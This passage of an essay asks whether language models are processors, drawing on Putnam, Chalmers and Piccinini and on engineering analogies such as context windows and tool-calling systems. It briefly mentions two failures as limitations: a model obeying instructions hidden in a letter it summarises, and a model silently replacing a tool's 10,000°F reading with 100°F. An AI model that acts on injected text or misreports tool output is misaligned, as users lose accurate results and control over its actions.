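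In 1988 Putnam turned this worry into a proof, which Chalmers sets out and criticises in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it. Suppose we want a rock to run a machine that alternates between states A and B each minute from 12:00 to 12:07. We define A as whatever state the rock is in during the odd minutes, and B as whatever state it is in during the even ones. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine requires. The same method works for any finite-state machine that takes no input, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object runs all of them. John Searle argued similarly that, under the right interpretation, a wall runs the word processor WordStar, and concluded that computation depends on the observer.

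If they are right, a language model computes, but so does the desk under the server. Jack Copeland objected that such matches are made up afterwards. To match the rock's last temperature to 1100, someone has to work out 1100 first, so nobody could use the rock to find the answer. With a real computer, we fix the match in advance and let the machine produce the later states.

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock reproduces one run of a machine without having the machine's structure. If a cloud had passed over, the rock would have gone through different states. The match also leaves out any state that didn't occur in that run, whereas a machine's rules cover all its states. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every rule, being in the state the rule starts from would cause the system to enter the state the rule leads to, even if the actual run never uses that rule.

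This requirement alone is too weak. A machine could run a long test of whether each number it receives is prime, then output zero either way. A much simpler device also outputs zero every time. Chalmers shows that if this device has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, we can match its states to every stage of the prime test, for all possible inputs. To exclude such cases, he divides the machine's state into parts, like the squares of a tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the machine's rules require. An object could fake this structure only by recording everything in every region. With three regions, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that such an object would still meet the requirement, although nobody could build it.

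Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that over a limited time every open system reproduces the trace of a machine running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. That argument is about whether the mind could be a computer program, but people who want to use a processor care about the rules that a particular run doesn't use, because they want to run other programs on it.

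### Parts with a function

On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, whether a system computes depends on what its parts are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares computing systems to organs. The digestive system has parts whose function is to digest, and a computer has parts whose function is to process strings of symbols (or something similar) by rules. The rules depend on differences between the symbols and not on what they are made of, so gears and transistors can do the same computation. A rock doesn't compute because its parts have no such function.

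Piccinini's account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. Suppose a faulty calculator gives 392 for 147 + 255, instead of 402. On the causal account, it has correctly computed some other function, whereas on Piccinini's account it has miscomputed, because its purpose is to add.

Piccinini has since proposed another account with Neal Anderson. The Brains Blog remarks that it moves away from the mechanistic framework. Their main condition is that the physical state must not reveal more about the course of the computation than the computational state does. A warming rock that stands for the sequence 0101 fails this condition, because its temperature reveals whether the current 0 is the first or the second, which the symbol 0 does not.

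### Three verdicts on a language model

In one sense a language model computes, because it is software running on a chip. Chalmers points out that a system can implement several computations at once, and that one program can run another. The harder question is whether the model also runs the procedure in its prompt.

A single correct trace is enough to satisfy the simple mapping account, but Chalmers's account also requires the model to write the right next line after lines that didn't come up in that run. The edited addition described earlier tests this. If the model goes from the altered carry to 392, the rule connecting the carry to the next column holds in a case the original run didn't include. Tokens also meet the requirement for separate parts, since the computer stores each one in its own place.

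A reasoning model that restores the original carry may be running a larger procedure, "add and check", whose state includes the earlier text. This counts as a computation on Chalmers's account, but it is a different procedure from the plain addition a user may have asked for.

Chalmers allows that the rules may only need to hold in most situations, so an occasional error need not disqualify a model. The new condition from Anderson and Piccinini looks harder to meet. Two texts can end with the same running total even if the earlier totals were correct in one and wrong in the other. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models without reasoning training made more errors after wrong totals. An observer can therefore predict what will happen next better from the full text than from the current total. A model that receives only the current state, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, avoids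 this problem.

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, whether a model counts as a computer depends on what its parts are for. Engineers assigned a function to each part of Percepta's interpreter, but nobody did so for the attention heads of an ordinary language model. Their function could instead come from training, which keeps weights because of what they do, much as evolution keeps organs. If that function is to predict text, a wrong carry may not be a malfunction, since text containing one may be likely. But reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it is reasonable to say that a reasoning model has the function of getting sums right and miscomputes when it gets them wrong.

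The random network that Lewandowski and colleagues fitted with a learned code is a harder case. Like Putnam, the researchers began with the rules they wanted and looked for a match. But they then fixed the code, and the system can go on to produce states nobody worked out in advance, which answers Copeland's objection. All 1,857 rules hold, including those a given run doesn't use, so the assembled system also meets Chalmers's condition. On the mechanistic account, the random weights had no function until the researchers found a use for them, just as a stone becomes a paperweight when someone puts it on a pile of letters. This is a further reason not to call the ability intrinsic to the untrained network.

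| Does it run the procedure? | Rock | Language model writing a trace | Random network with a learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes | Yes, if the trace is correct | Yes |
| Chalmers | No | Yes, if it would also write the right line after other states | Yes, together with its code and its string |
| Piccinini's mechanistic account | No | Yes, if training or the user has given it that function | Only once it has the code |

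### What engineers expect of a processor

A chip maker publishes a manual that defines each of the chip's instructions. Programmers combine these instructions into programs, which the chip receives at run time. Running the same program on the same input gives the same result, apart from rare faults. The chip keeps a few values in its registers, and nearly everything else, including the program, is in memory outside the chip.

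Language models come closest to a general-purpose processor in their ability to take new programs at run time. A user can describe a procedure in a prompt, and a strong model will often follow it, even when the prompt redefines familiar symbols. However, language models have nothing like an instruction set. Any sentence can serve as an instruction, but many, such as "summarise this letter", don't determine a single result the way "add one to this binary number" does. A chip also keeps track of which part of memory it is executing, whereas a prompt mixes instructions and data in the same text, so a model asked to summarise a letter may obey an instruction inside it.

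The case for calling a model a processor is weakest on predictability, as the measured error rates show. Critics and enthusiasts most often misunderstand each other about memory. A model needs other software to store a long computation and feed it back, so critics conclude that it isn't a computer. They are right if "computer" means a complete machine. But processor chips also need outside memory. Many designs give programs 32 general registers of 64 bits, which hold 256 bytes in all. A chip with only those registers couldn't run a spreadsheet by itself, yet engineers still call it a processor. Needing outside memory therefore doesn't count against calling a model a processor.

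Enthusiasts who accept this defence must concede that universality belongs to the model and its outside memory together. The defence also works only if the outside software is just memory. In Schuurmans's 2023 experiment, the outside program did part of the processor's work by moving the tape head.

The context window doesn't clearly correspond to any one part of a computer. Meijer compares it to main memory, but notes that models pay more attention to the beginning and end of a text than to the middle. On that view, a model and its window form a small complete computer. Others compare the window to registers, because the model works on it directly and has to bring everything else into it. A million-token window holds about 8,000 times as much as 256 bytes of registers, but ordinary decoding can't overwrite a token the way a chip can overwrite a register.

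### Clerks, prompts and tools

Before there were electronic computers, a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate. Turing arrived at his machine in 1936 by considering a person who calculates with a pencil on squared paper, looks at a few symbols at a time and follows fixed rules. The proposals to treat a language model as a computer all assign the model a role in this process.

Lewandowski and colleagues divide the history of computing into three ages. In the first, people carried out instructions written in ordinary language. In the second, which has lasted about 80 years, machines carried out the instructions, but people needed years of training to specify each step. In the third, the instructions are in ordinary language again, and a language model carries them out. They trace this hope to Leibniz, who in the 17th century imagined settling questions by translating them into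 a universal language and reasoning mechanically. This history describes well how people give instructions, but it is too generous about how models execute them. Their own proof used a prompt containing 1,857 exact rules, which resembles the second age much more than the third.

The idea of a natural-language computer dates from 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT began to call a model repeatedly to work through a task. In this design, the model is the processor, the context window is main memory, a searchable database is the disk, and the code that connects the calls is the program. Meijer mentions a similar idea from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the model is the central processor of an operating system. An operation such as summarising a page does far more than a chip's instruction, but it is slower, less exact and less reliable.

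Meijer's 2024 neural computer, by contrast, has an instruction set made up of tools, such as a weather service. The model writes the calls, and other software runs the tools. Meijer compares the model to a branch predictor, the part of a chip that guesses which instruction comes next, except that the model writes the program as it goes instead of working on an existing one.

| | Instructions | Who or what performs a step | Memory |
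|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | A book of rules | The clerk | Paper |
| Ordinary computer | A program | The chip | Memory chips |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | The system prompt | The model | The string of tokens |
| Natural-language computer | Prompts and the code connecting them | The model | The context window and a database |
| Meijer | Tool calls that the model writes | The tools | The context window and outside storage |

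Meijer's computer could work well even if the model never added two numbers, so its success would not show that a model can execute a procedure in its tokens. Meijer also prefers to have other software manage the context window, noting that in an ordinary computer the operating system, not the processor, handles virtual memory. In MemGPT, a rival system, the model controls what moves in and out of its window.

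### A processor that misreads its instructions

One of Meijer's examples is a good argument against calling a model a processor at all. A weather tool reports that Palo Alto is sunny and 10,000°F, and the model tells the user it is 100°F because that is more plausible. A person might welcome the correction, but a processor doesn't change a value because it is implausible. Meijer's remedy is to give the model only a name for the value, such as @weatherPaloAlto, and have other software fill in the temperature at the end. Token-only execution can't use this remedy when the model has to do the arithmetic, because the model then needs the digits.

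On this view, a device is not a processor in the ordinary sense if its behavior can't be specified in a manual. Programmers write compilers, operating systems and applications on top of one another because each layer can rely on the one below. If the bottom layer sometimes interprets the same instruction differently, every layer above it has to allow for this.

Defenders can reply that the human clerks once called computers also misread instructions. Piccinini's account supports this reply, since a system that miscomputes, such as a calculator with a sticky key, is still a computing system. Error correction can also make up for some mistakes, as voting did in the million-move run.

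These replies work for random slips. The Palo Alto error is different because it depends on what the number means. A fault in a chip's adder may affect some numbers more than others, but it won't depend on whether they are plausible temperatures. A model that still treats + as addition after the prompt has redefined it will tend to repeat the mistake every time, so voting would not correct it. It therefore makes more sense to call a model a processor for particular kinds of instruction than a processor without qualification. A chip's manual lists the instructions the chip can execute, but nobody has such a list for a language model, so users have to find out by testing.

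### Limits in principle and limits in practice

Sceptics sometimes present a failure they have observed as proof of a permanent limit. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts their arguments by the kind of limit they imply. The categories concern the ability to produce language as well as people do, but they also fit the execution of procedures:

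| Claim about the task | An example from execution |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can do it | Deciding whether any given program will halt |
| An algorithm exists but takes too long | Exhaustive search through an exponential number of cases |
| A model could do it but can't learn to from a feasible amount of data | A small model that barely improves after training on 5,000 solutions |
| The model can't represent the solution | Combining a long enough list of rearrangements in one pass, if a standard conjecture holds |
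| The task is not computation at all | "Following a rule requires understanding it" |

Limits of the kind in the first row are certain, but they apply to laptops too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a further proof that every model must be wrong about something. The proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines a function that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's answer on the second input, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one input wrong. The same construction works against any list of programs that always give an answer. Because the function is defined specifically to make each model fail, the proof doesn't show whether a model can do long addition.

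Guerzhoy finds a similar gap in a claimed proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-level AI. According to Guerzhoy, the argument proves that some functions are too hard to learn but does not establish whether human language is one of them.

Other limits depend on how people run the model. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020) argues that because a standard model does only a modest amount of computation (polynomial in the length of the text) before each symbol, it can't match a distribution whose next symbol is harder to compute than that, however much data it trains on. A model that may write out its working first can run many passes before it gives the answer. Guerzhoy observes that an n-gram model, which chooses each token from the previous few, can't add arbitrarily long numbers. This is true when the model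 continues a text in the ordinary way, because the digits it needs soon fall outside the few tokens it uses. The universal 4-gram table described earlier avoids this problem because other software supplies the symbols it needs.

Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about what models can learn, even when they sound like claims about what is possible. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller showed that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained only on text could do so. GPT-3 could do such sums the same year.

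Guerzhoy also describes an intermediate category of arguments that seem to report current failings but would establish a fundamental limit if they were correct. The claimed ceiling of 19 to 31 steps belongs in this category. The failures were observed, but attributing them to the transformer architecture, as Guo and colleagues do, would require a proof. Taelin likewise inferred a fundamental limit from current failures when he predicted that GPTs would never solve his puzzle. An observed limit is still useful to anyone choosing a model today, but it may not apply to the next model.

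### From "universal" to "able to reason"

Lewandowski and colleagues also draw a conclusion about reasoning. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer can reason, however we define reasoning.
2. A universal machine can do anything a computer can.
3. A language model is universal if its output is chained in the right way.
4. So a language model run in this way can reason.

Someone who thinks reasoning isn't computation will reject the first step. If we accept that step, the conclusion follows, but "can" means only that some input would make the system run a program that reasons. In this sense, a 1980s home computer can also reason, given enough memory and time.

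Suppose a clerk who has never played chess follows a chess program by hand and, after years of work on each move, beats a grandmaster. We wouldn't conclude that the clerk is good at chess. Chalmers says of a similar case that the marks on the paper have a different causal organisation from the person's brain. If minds come from running programs, he adds, we should attribute mental properties to a system together with a particular program. By the same reasoning, if Llama 4 simulated a program that reasons, the reasoning would belong to the simulated program, and we would learn nothing about how well Llama 4 reasons when someone asks it a question.

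Poggio and Buchet make a similar leap when they argue that transformers are equivalent to Turing machines and that language models are therefore "not just parrots". Their theorem doesn't cover what a given model has learned, so a trained model may still be just a parrot. In their account, gradient descent produces the program, which is stored in the weights. That makes a trained model less like a general-purpose processor and more like an appliance, whose program is fixed at the factory. To be general-purpose in the engineer's sense, a model must also have learned to run the programs that users put in the prompt.

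A model that isn't universal may still be able to reason. A model confined to a fixed window can't carry out arbitrarily long computations, but neither can a person without pencil and paper, and people can still reason in their heads.
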